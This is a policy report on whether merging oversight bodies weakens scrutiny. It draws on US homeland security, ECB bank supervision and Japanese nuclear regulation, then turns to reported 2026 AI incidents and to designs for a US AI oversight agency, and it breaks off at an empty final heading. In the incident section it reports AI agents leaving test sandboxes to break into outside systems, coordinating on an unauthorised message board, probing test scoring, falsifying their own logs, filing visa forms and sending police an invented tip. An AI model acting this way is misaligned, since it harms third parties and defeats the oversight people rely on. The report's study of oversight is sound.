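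1. The auditors sent a written request to a coordinator in the relevant part of the department, even if they had already met the officials who held the document.
2. The coordinator passed it to those officials and consulted that part's lawyers.
3. The lawyers could consult the department's central legal office, which also attended the opening meeting of each audit.

In December 2006 the GAO asked for inspection reports on 23 immigration detention facilities. The last four arrived in April 2007, a week before Rabkin testified, and nobody had given him a satisfactory explanation for the delay. The department also took a month to produce a contract for detainees' telephone services, then blacked out almost all of it because a lawyer considered it privileged. The auditors got a readable copy two weeks later.

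The GAO had also arranged to watch a June 2006 exercise that tested whether agencies could keep working during an emergency. Two days beforehand, the department told the auditors to stay away. In November 2006, when the GAO had planned to publish its findings, the department gave it a third of the agencies' reports on the exercise, without the agencies' names. The department withheld the rest until March 2007, arguing that participants would be less open in future exercises if outsiders read their comments.

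The department's own inspector general, Richard Skinner, had similar trouble. "It's not a denial of information, but it's very cumbersome to obtain information," he said, according to AviationPros' *GAO* (2007). A department spokesman called the suggestion that its top lawyer had blocked access "baseless" and said lawyers sometimes needed to be involved because the information was sensitive (Government Executive's *Watchdogs say Homeland Security office has delayed probes* (2007)). Rabkin accepted that some documents were sensitive, but the GAO had to protect them as strictly as the department did. He proposed that lawyers screen only the exceptional ones.

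One programme in the same department worked much better. Congress provided $1.2 billion for border barriers and surveillance technology but withheld $950 million of it until the department had written a spending plan, the GAO had reviewed it and Congress had approved it. Border officials gave the auditors office space, draft documents and access to managers at every level. The department submitted the plan on 4 December 2006, and the GAO reported on it to the House and Senate on 7 and 13 December.

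Officials produced even unfinished drafts promptly when they needed the auditors' review before they could spend the money, which suggests that the department's size and the sensitivity of its work don't fully explain the delays. Rabkin's testimony can't show that the merger itself slowed the offices down, because he compared the department with other agencies and not with the same offices before 2003. Managers chose to centralize control of requests a year after the department opened.

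### Bank supervision and the missing auditor

Until November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. In some countries, the national audit office could check how well the supervisor did this. The ECB then began directly supervising about 120 of the largest banking groups under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks and supplied many of the staff who examined the large ones.

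After the ECB took over supervision of large banks in 2014, national auditors could not examine how it did that work. A German auditor could still examine how Germany's regulator had handled a small savings bank, but not how the ECB had handled Deutsche Bank. The amount of access lost varied by country, since some audit offices had little right to examine bank supervision even before 2014.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, was the obvious replacement, but it may audit only the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". Governments had agreed this limit to protect the central bank's independence in setting interest rates. When they also made the ECB responsible for bank supervision in 2013, they told the auditors to take the new role into account but left the limit unchanged, so a restriction designed for monetary policy also applied to audits of supervision.

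The European Court of Auditors first examined the new system in *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), whose subtitle described it as a "good start" that needed further improvement. Neven Mates, who led the audit, said that the ECB had withheld many documents and had argued that the auditors didn't need them. As a result, the auditors could complete only part of the audit, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*. The ECB again refused to provide documents for a second audit, published in January 2018, on how it prepares for a bank's failure.

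In December 2017 several national audit offices, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, concluded in a joint report that nobody was examining how the ECB actually supervised banks, and that "self-reporting alone is not enough" (Algemene Rekenkamer's *Risky audit gaps in banking supervision* (2017)). Audit offices have an interest in wider powers for auditors, but the ECB also thought that the auditors' mandate excluded most supervisory work.

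The ECB had reasons for caution. A leaked assessment of a weak bank could make depositors withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Supervisors who expect an auditor to criticise every judgement may also choose the option that is easiest to defend. The auditors replied that taxpayers might have to pay if a bank failed. In January 2019 their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, cited three occasions when the ECB had denied access, and he asked the European Parliament and national governments to change the rules if necessary. "We are not seeking to audit monetary policy," he said, according to Bloomberg's *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019).

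The two institutions signed an agreement that August, ending a gap that had lasted almost five years. The agreement lets the auditors "seek and obtain all the documents" they need to audit supervision, and has them read sensitive files on individual banks at the ECB's premises (European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019)). Reading files on site is a fairly ordinary precaution, and nothing obvious had prevented the ECB from offering it in 2016.

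The agreement seems to have made a difference. In May 2023 the Court of Auditors published an audit of how the ECB supervised credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay. The auditors examined the supervision of a sample of banks and found that the ECB had not demanded proportionately more capital from those with higher risks. They could not have discovered that from the ECB's general procedures alone. Still, a single critical audit doesn't show that the ECB now hands over everything. The agreement also did nothing for national auditors and left the limited mandate in place, so the Court and the ECB could disagree again about what an audit requires.

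By contrast, the 2013 rules gave members of the European Parliament a vote on the appointment of the ECB's chief bank supervisor, regular hearings, an annual report and confidential access to a record of the supervisory board's proceedings. National parliaments can send the ECB written questions and invite its officials to appear. Since 2020 the ECB has also published, for most of the large banks, how much extra capital each must hold. Many banks had previously kept this figure private.

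The move therefore gave the European Parliament and the public some information but removed an independent check. A member of the European Parliament could ask the chief supervisor whether the ECB was being firm enough with risky banks, but had little way to test the answer until auditors could see the files.

### Several nuclear regulators and no records

Japan had several nuclear safety bodies before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated power stations from inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body of experts, checked NISA's reviews, and the science ministry handled research reactors. In principle, this gave Japan the kind of backup that Landau recommended.

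In October 2011 Japan's parliament, the Diet, created a commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. It was the first independent commission of its kind in the country's constitutional history. The commission could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its investigative powers to get them. Its ten members interviewed 1,167 people. They opened all 19 of their meetings to observers and broadcast all but the first online, in Japanese and English.

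The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) concluded that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA, the nuclear regulator, did not publish or keep records of its evaluations or its instructions to reconsider the plant's tsunami defences, so outsiders could not learn how exposed the plant was.

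NISA had also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a total loss of electricity because one was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. When the commission requested evidence of this exchange, NISA repeatedly failed to respond, and the commission had to use its legal right to demand the evidence.

The regulators were equally lenient about earthquakes. New guidelines in 2006 required companies to recheck their plants. TEPCO found it needed to reinforce much of Fukushima Daiichi but postponed its own deadline from June 2009 to January 2016 without telling the public. NISA knew the reinforcements were necessary and let the delay continue. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that later melted down.

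The Nuclear Safety Commission did not provide an effective second opinion. The investigators found that it had gone along with TEPCO's inaction, just as NISA had. In 1991 a panel of the commission had declared that companies should decide how to prepare for severe accidents. The two regulators were formally separate, but neither was willing to challenge the industry, so outsiders gained little from having both.

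The investigators recommended a single new regulator, but they treated consolidation and openness as separate requirements. They wanted consolidation mainly so that the regulator could communicate and decide quickly in an emergency. For openness, they called for minutes of all its dealings with power companies, politicians and bodies that promote nuclear power, and for the regulator to explain its decisions to the Diet. They also warned that renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

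### Japan's public regulator and its private conversations

The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September 2012 with five commissioners, whose appointments need the Diet's consent. That day it adopted rules requiring public discussion of regulatory matters (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). Its founding law also requires it to report to the Diet (Nuclear Regulation Authority). The Diet's lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues in 2013, though the investigators had asked for a permanent one.

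The public could now see disagreements among the regulator's commissioners. In February 2023 the authority voted four to one for a plan to let reactors operate beyond the existing 60-year limit. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, saying that the change was not based on new scientific findings and did not improve safety.

But officials had prepared part of that decision in private. A leak in December 2022 revealed that the authority's staff had been discussing the plan with the economy ministry for months. The staff said their record-keeping rules did not cover meetings with other ministries, according to *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency*, a commentary carried by RNA News. The authority then told them to record and publish such meetings, but exempted telephone calls. In February 2023, it released papers about the earlier contacts with much of the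 text blacked out (RNA News, *"Confusion to the public" and "embarrassing expressions"*, 2023).

Some of the staff also had close ties to the institutions they were supposed to keep at a distance. From summer 2022, former economy ministry officials held the top three staff posts. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, objects that the authority's licensing department includes staff seconded from companies it regulates. A regulator needs nuclear expertise, and most of it is in the industry, so the authority would find it difficult to avoid this objection completely. But the secondments give the public more reason to want a record of what happens between formal meetings.

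A more serious failure concerned the Hamaoka plant, in an earthquake-prone area of central Japan. In September 2023 the authority approved the estimate that the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had made of the strongest shaking the plant might face. In February 2025 a whistleblower reported that the company might have used different data from what it had presented, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The company had picked data that made the danger look smaller.

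The public learned of this only in January 2026, 11 months after the tip. The authority normally publishes its exchanges with power companies but hesitated in this case, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). Protecting the whistleblower and the evidence could justify some delay, but less so after May 2025, when officials began questioning the company about the matter. The authority suspended its review of the plant in December and moved the discussion to public meetings after the announcement. In May 2026 it decided to consider criminal penalties for false statements in safety applications (Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026)).

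The authority's protected channel for whistleblowers exposed the fraud. Public meetings would not have, because everyone there saw only the data the company had selected. Open meetings would help an AI overseer just as little if it relied on developers' own test results.

### Separating the merger from the rules

All three governments could have merged the same functions and adopted different rules on access. The table below therefore lists the two choices separately.

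| | US homeland security | Euro-area bank supervision | Japanese nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | White House coordinator from 2001; department with parts of 22 agencies from 2003 | Large banks move from national supervisors to the ECB in 2014 | One commission replaces several bodies in 2012 |
| Access rules adopted with it | Confirmed secretary; FOIA exemption for volunteered infrastructure information; central handling of GAO requests from 2004 | Hearings and reports for the European Parliament; the ECB's existing limit on audits | Public meetings, published exchanges with companies, reports to the Diet |
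| Legislators | No public testimony from Ridge until June 2002, then regular testimony | European Parliament gains hearings and records | Diet gains reports and a say on appointments |
| Auditors or investigators | GAO waits months for documents | National auditors lose large banks; European auditors refused documents | Parliamentary commission had to compel evidence from the old regulator |
| Public | Loses access to some company information | Gains bank-by-bank capital requirements from 2020 | Can watch decisions, but not all staff contacts with ministries |
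| What restored or widened access | The president's need for votes, then a statute; funds that depended on GAO review | The 2019 agreement, for European auditors only | A parliamentary inquiry, then leaks and a whistleblower |

Japan is the clearest case of scrutiny improving after consolidation, but the disaster and the inquiry put pressure on the government that an ordinary reorganisation would not. The old system had also been so closed that almost any published record would have been an improvement. The American and European cases show that access can narrow when a function moves to an office with stronger confidentiality rules, even if that was not the purpose of the move.

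These three chosen cases can't show how often consolidation weakens scrutiny. Each is well known because legislators or auditors complained, or because a disaster led to an investigation. Mergers that changed access little attract less attention and are harder to find. Estimating how often scrutiny weakens would require a list of comparable reorganisations, chosen without regard to outcome, and the same measures of access before and after each one.

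## How did legislators and the public learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems. Most of these cases became public because a company searched its own logs and then reported what it found. Governments and legislators usually heard about them afterwards.

### One disclosure led to the others

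The first incident to become public was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI's agents left their cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

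OpenAI then faced pressure from other AI executives to explain what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. The report came out on 26 August. Outsiders did not learn until that month that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test sessions in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the breaches between April and July.

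In August, while gathering logs for an outside investigation by METR, an independent AI research organisation, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the breaches as closer to operational failures, saying the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It published the log of the case that worried it most, so other researchers can check that conclusion.

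### Ninety-eight days in Australia

OpenAI discovered a breach in Australia during its own review after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June, one of its agents, researching medical spending, got past the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, 98 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

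Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that help explain the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so up to 55 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI took at least 29 more days to tell the Australian government, which told the public 14 days later.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. They saw it after almost 36 hours and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. That afternoon an aide to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, had asked whether anyone had told the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials seem to have shared the news within the government partly because they expected awkward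 questions from outside.

Gallagher's staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. On 16 September the company had published six reports of misbehaving models, none of them about the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because OpenAI has a slower publication process for cases that affect outsiders. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

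Some delay was reasonable while technicians checked how far the agent had got. But an agreement like that would have given the government a say in when Australians heard about a weakness in its own website. The public knows about the request only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the papers and Gallagher tabled them in parliament on 23 November.

### Visa forms and a false tip

In late September Anthropic's continuing search found another batch of cases, including the 20 visa applications to the State Department. On 28 September Anthropic also found that on 18 July a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter had caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later.

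Anthropic named none of the affected organisations, because some had asked it not to. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* credits the New York Times with first reporting the visa applications, which a State Department spokesman confirmed. The Philadelphia police issued their own press release.

Sources disagree about when the 20 visa applications were filed. A State Department official said 19 were filed in August 2025 and the last in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If the official is right, the department had most of the forms for over a year without anyone recognising them as the work of an AI agent, which would have limited what records requests and subpoenas could reveal.

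The Super Intelligence Force issued a public statement on 9 October, the day Anthropic contacted it, saying that the company had reported unauthorised use of government systems. It also told AI companies that notifying the affected parties and repairing the harm was "not optional", though it specified no penalties.

### Cases that outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. The AI Incident Database lists the case. The institute was running the tests itself, so it didn't have to wait for a company to report the problem. It also had some reason to keep quiet, because the agents were under its supervision.

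Transluce, an outside AI laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents probably from OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

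Google's case is much less clear. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news story about the Medicare breach, mentions that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It doesn't explain who disclosed this or when.

The table counts days from the earliest event in each case. All dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Case | Event | Who knew first | When a government knew | When legislators and the public knew | Who disclosed it | Days until public |
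|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5, then 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September | Australian prime minister | 98 |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | April–July | Anthropic, in July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to 120 |
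| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | Anthropic, in August | Unclear | After 31 August | Anthropic | More than 212 |
| Gemini breaches | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK live-internet actions | Unclear | Probably the UK institute | When the institute knew | Unclear | UK institute | Unclear |
| Visa applications | August 2025–May 2026, or May–August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 9 October | New York Times and State Department | 404–434, or 131–161 |
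| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police | 83 |

Where the dates are known, there is no sign that legislators outside the government learned of the incidents before the public did. Their inquiries began with information that had already been published.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent groups, work at its offices for six days. METR took no payment. The researchers' findings, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, made the scale of the July attack clearer. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find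 out how the test's scoring worked.

Some agents had also falsified records of their own commands. About 7% of the logs the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, though METR considered these small in scale. An overseer that relies on a company's logs would need to know this, because even an honest company could hand over misleading ones.

OpenAI decided which period the researchers would examine. METR (2026) says they focused on 7–13 July, and that earlier incidents, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation were out of scope. The researchers could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not establish when OpenAI's managers knew about it.

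METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers logs from outside the period of the breaches, and lets employees share confidential information, so METR should be able to examine the company's own conduct more closely. But both companies chose to admit the researchers, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

### What legislators obtained

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI about the period before the attack, sending it 16 questions on 9 September with a deadline of 1 October. He accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. The METR assessment doesn't prove that, because OpenAI's awareness was outside its scope, but the earlier warning signs make it a fair question. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not query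 the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. In a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks. Both senators sent letters rather than subpoenas. In response, an OpenAI spokesman pointed to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

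Australian legislators questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in person on 6 October, when both companies appeared before a committee of MPs and senators in Sydney. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to come and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Neither company was due to attend an earlier hearing on 1 October before a separate Senate committee, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026).

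Kwon apologised and testified that ministers had not heard directly because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI would now notify people even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company was also reviewing tests back to November 2025.

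Kwon admitted that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Anthropic's Dave Orr told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of logs and found nothing similar in Australia. The committee couldn't verify Orr's answer, but it is now on the public record if another case turns up.

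More than two dozen U.S. House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to assess the causes of future incidents through its members' contacts in industry and government. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on those contacts being willing to talk.

### The licensing files in one department

Legislators did obtain detailed government records in one case, the chip approvals that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. On 22 December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks had asked the Commerce Department for details of all applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, and of any approvals (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)). The public saw the records 332 days later, when the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used his powers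 under the export control act to release them. His committee said that withholding them was "contrary to the national interest".

Commerce had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The committee noted that every Nvidia and AMD application had rated the risk of diversion as low. Mast called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Commerce replied that its licensing followed a January rule with significant national security requirements, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

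Having one department in charge probably made it easier for the committee to publish totals for individual buyers. Commerce held both the applications and the decisions, and the committee had a statutory right to them. Hawley had no comparable file to request from an agency, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about the July attack.

But Mast released the files when a scandal over Nvidia had already put chip smuggling in the news, and he might not have released them otherwise.

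Information from a second agency, the Pentagon, let readers of the release judge Commerce's decisions. The committee pointed out that the Pentagon lists four of the approved buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, as Chinese military companies. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) qualifies this criticism by noting that only Tencent was on the list when the applications went in. The Pentagon added the other three in June.

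### What one confidential channel would have hidden

If companies had reported all these incidents only to a single federal office that couldn't publish them, the public would still have known that someone attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face noticed and said so. But the public might never have learned that the attacker was OpenAI.

Anthropic's four breaches would most likely have stayed secret, because the company was the main source of information about all of them. Philadelphia's police would not have known to look in their spam folder, and the State Department might not have recognised the visa forms. Transluce and the British institute could still have published what they had seen themselves. Public knowledge of the Medicare case would have depended on whether the American office told the Australian government and what its ministers chose to announce.

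Confidential reporting would probably have hindered the discovery of other incidents as well as limiting publicity. Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old logs, where they found the Medicare breach, Anthropic's first three breaches and the visa applications. If the first report had gone into a confidential file, Anthropic might not have started looking in July.

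However, a capable office could have prompted the same searches by ordering every developer to check its logs as soon as the first report arrived, including companies that did not want to look. A known contact with a fixed deadline would also have avoided some of the delay in Australia. A 72-hour reporting rule, counted from 12 August, would have cut about 26 days from the 29 that OpenAI is known to have waited, but it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI discovered the breach.

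Much of the loss would also disappear if companies had to tell the affected organisations as well as the office, as the Super Intelligence Force now demands. Each organisation would then have the facts itself and could decide to speak publicly, as the Philadelphia police did. Some will prefer not to, as several of the organisations in Anthropic's October report asked the company not to name them.

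The table omits undisclosed incidents, so it is a poor sample of what happened in 2026. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age, but the public can name only a few of them. Companies that searched their logs and published the results may look worse than those that never searched. The delays in the table are probably also shorter than the true average, because incidents that companies are still hiding have no disclosure date.

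## Which designs keep a single AI agency open to scrutiny?

A law that sends AI companies' reports to one office can also require that office to share them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires this for only some information, so its clauses help show what Congress would have to add.

### Telling Congress

Congress can require an agency to share information without waiting for a request, as it did when it told the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". Members then don't need to know what to ask for. The duty also binds the agency whichever party is in charge, whereas the use of subpoenas depends on the majority. Democrats expect to rely heavily on subpoenas next year, according to Lau and colleagues, but a later majority that is friendlier to the president could stop issuing them.

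The House of Representatives' text of the July bill treats ordinary incidents very differently from emergencies. For ordinary incidents, the under secretary would send Congress anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting by 1 January 2028. The report would leave out anything that could compromise a trade secret, a company's risk controls or national security. A committee might wait a year to learn that developers had lost control of their models four times, and the report would not name them.

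The Secretary of Commerce would have three days to send the commerce and judiciary committees of each chamber any emergency order restricting a model. The Secretary would have to include the basis for the order and any technical assessment, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

The bill has no matching duty when the Secretary decides not to act. The private auditors that the office would license must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they think a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary does not act on the warning, the bill does not require anyone to inform Congress. This is probably the most serious gap in the bill, since courts rarely hear challenges to an overseer that was too lenient. Congress could close much of it by requiring the Secretary to send the same committees written reasons for each decision not to act.

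A duty to inform the legislature achieves little if officials brief only a few members who can't judge what they hear. In July 2003, after a secret briefing on a National Security Agency surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff. A senator alone with a classified report on a model's hacking abilities would have the same problem. Each committee therefore needs a few technical staff with security clearances, and a rule that lets them attend briefings. Their salaries would cost little, but background checks can take months.

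Senate confirmation lets senators hold an official to promises made at the hearing. Trahan's November revision of the bill would require confirmation. But a president can often delay it by using an acting official, who can normally serve for up to 210 days after a vacancy and for longer while a nomination is pending.

Congress can also give an agency's powers an expiry date, so that officials have to explain to Congress how they have used them before it renews them. This can fail if Congress is deadlocked. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after repeated deadlock. Lau and colleagues report that agencies still expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under existing certifications, although Congress had set no new conditions.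 An AI law could limit the damage from a similar deadlock by letting emergency powers expire while reporting duties continue.

### Watchdogs for the overseer

An inspector general can demand a department's internal records, and so is well placed to find out whether officials softened a test result. The Commerce Department already has an inspector general, whose authority would automatically cover a new AI office there.

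President Trump has shown how weak an inspector general's job security is. On the night of 24 January 2025 he dismissed about 17 of them by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. That September Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

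In February 2025 Trump also dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after that inspector general's office published a report on how the administration's cuts had weakened checks on humanitarian aid. The dismissal came too late to suppress the report. An AI law could protect completed findings in a similar way by requiring the inspector general to send them to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. This would not protect an investigation that was still unfinished when the president dismissed the inspector general.

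The GAO is safer from this kind of pressure, since the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the tasks the bills give it don't include checking what the overseer did with the warnings it received. Under the June draft, according to FedScoop, the GAO would evaluate how federal agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that "unduly burden" AI infrastructure. Under the July bill, it would report each year on whether there are enough licensed auditors and whether they are independent of the industry.

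A committee can already ask the GAO to do that, but an annual mandate would make it happen even when no member suspected a problem. Congress could also withhold part of the office's budget until the GAO confirmed that it had received the documents it requested. Withholding money this way worked with border security spending in 2006. The main drawbacks are that the mandate would take up officials' time and the GAO would need to hire people who understand model testing.

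### Employees and licensed auditors

Employees of AI companies often know about a problem before any official does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, would protect whistleblowers across the AI industry from retaliation, and employees could not sign that protection away. When the sponsors turned the draft's safety rules into the July bill, they left out the whistleblower section. The July bill would still let anyone, including an employee, send the under secretary a confidential incident report, but it would not stop the company from firing that employee afterwards.

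Existing law fills only part of this gap. A 2016 federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. But an engineer worried about a dangerous model may have no violation to report, because much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. California's law protects some of these employees. A federal version should also let them go to Congress and the inspector general, because an employee who says the agency ignored a warning gains nothing by reporting that to the agency itself.

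Licensed auditors would give the government a second account of what happens inside a company. Under the July bill, only "very large" developers would have to hire one. This category, which probably includes about five companies, covers those that over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The auditor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time so the company couldn't edit it first. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

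The auditor has some reason to be frank. It can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But it may be lenient because the company chooses it and presumably pays it. The under secretary could reduce the risk of leniency by demanding an extra assessment at any time. However, as in Ball's plan for private certifiers, the government would have power over every auditor.

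The bill would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and even then a victim couldn't obtain documents until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal. Auditing firms may not take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but these limits would mean that courts see less of what the auditors knew.

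### An accident investigator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation, not the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. Congress set up the board inside the Transportation Department in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975, because investigators sometimes have to criticise the department's regulators. The board can issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but it cannot regulate. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

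The board's independence helped after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in January 2024. Two months later, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of 25 employees on the team that handled such panels. Boeing provided them shortly after the hearing. The board had the technical knowledge to see what was missing, and senators made it embarrassing for Boeing to withhold the names.

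An equivalent body for AI could have looked at more of the Hugging Face attack than METR and Redwood did. OpenAI limited those researchers to one week in July. A body with subpoena power could have demanded the warnings from the weeks before it and asked what federal officials knew. The July bill creates no such body, and the under secretary would have no subpoena power.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This access helps only if someone has a duty to use it, and auditors hired by the developer may not want that duty.

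In 2022 the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a cybersecurity investigator modelled on the NTSB but without subpoena power or a statute of its own. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft was detailed and critical of the company. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI investigator that existed only by executive order could be dissolved the same way.

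Independent investigations can still be slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major report, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model involved. Publishing preliminary findings within a month, as the board usually does for major crashes, would help. The NTSB covers planes, trains, ships, pipelines and roads with about 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million a year, so an AI unit would probably cost much less. To encourage candour, US law keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI unit might need the same rule, and injured people would then have to prove their case with other evidence.

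### What the public would see

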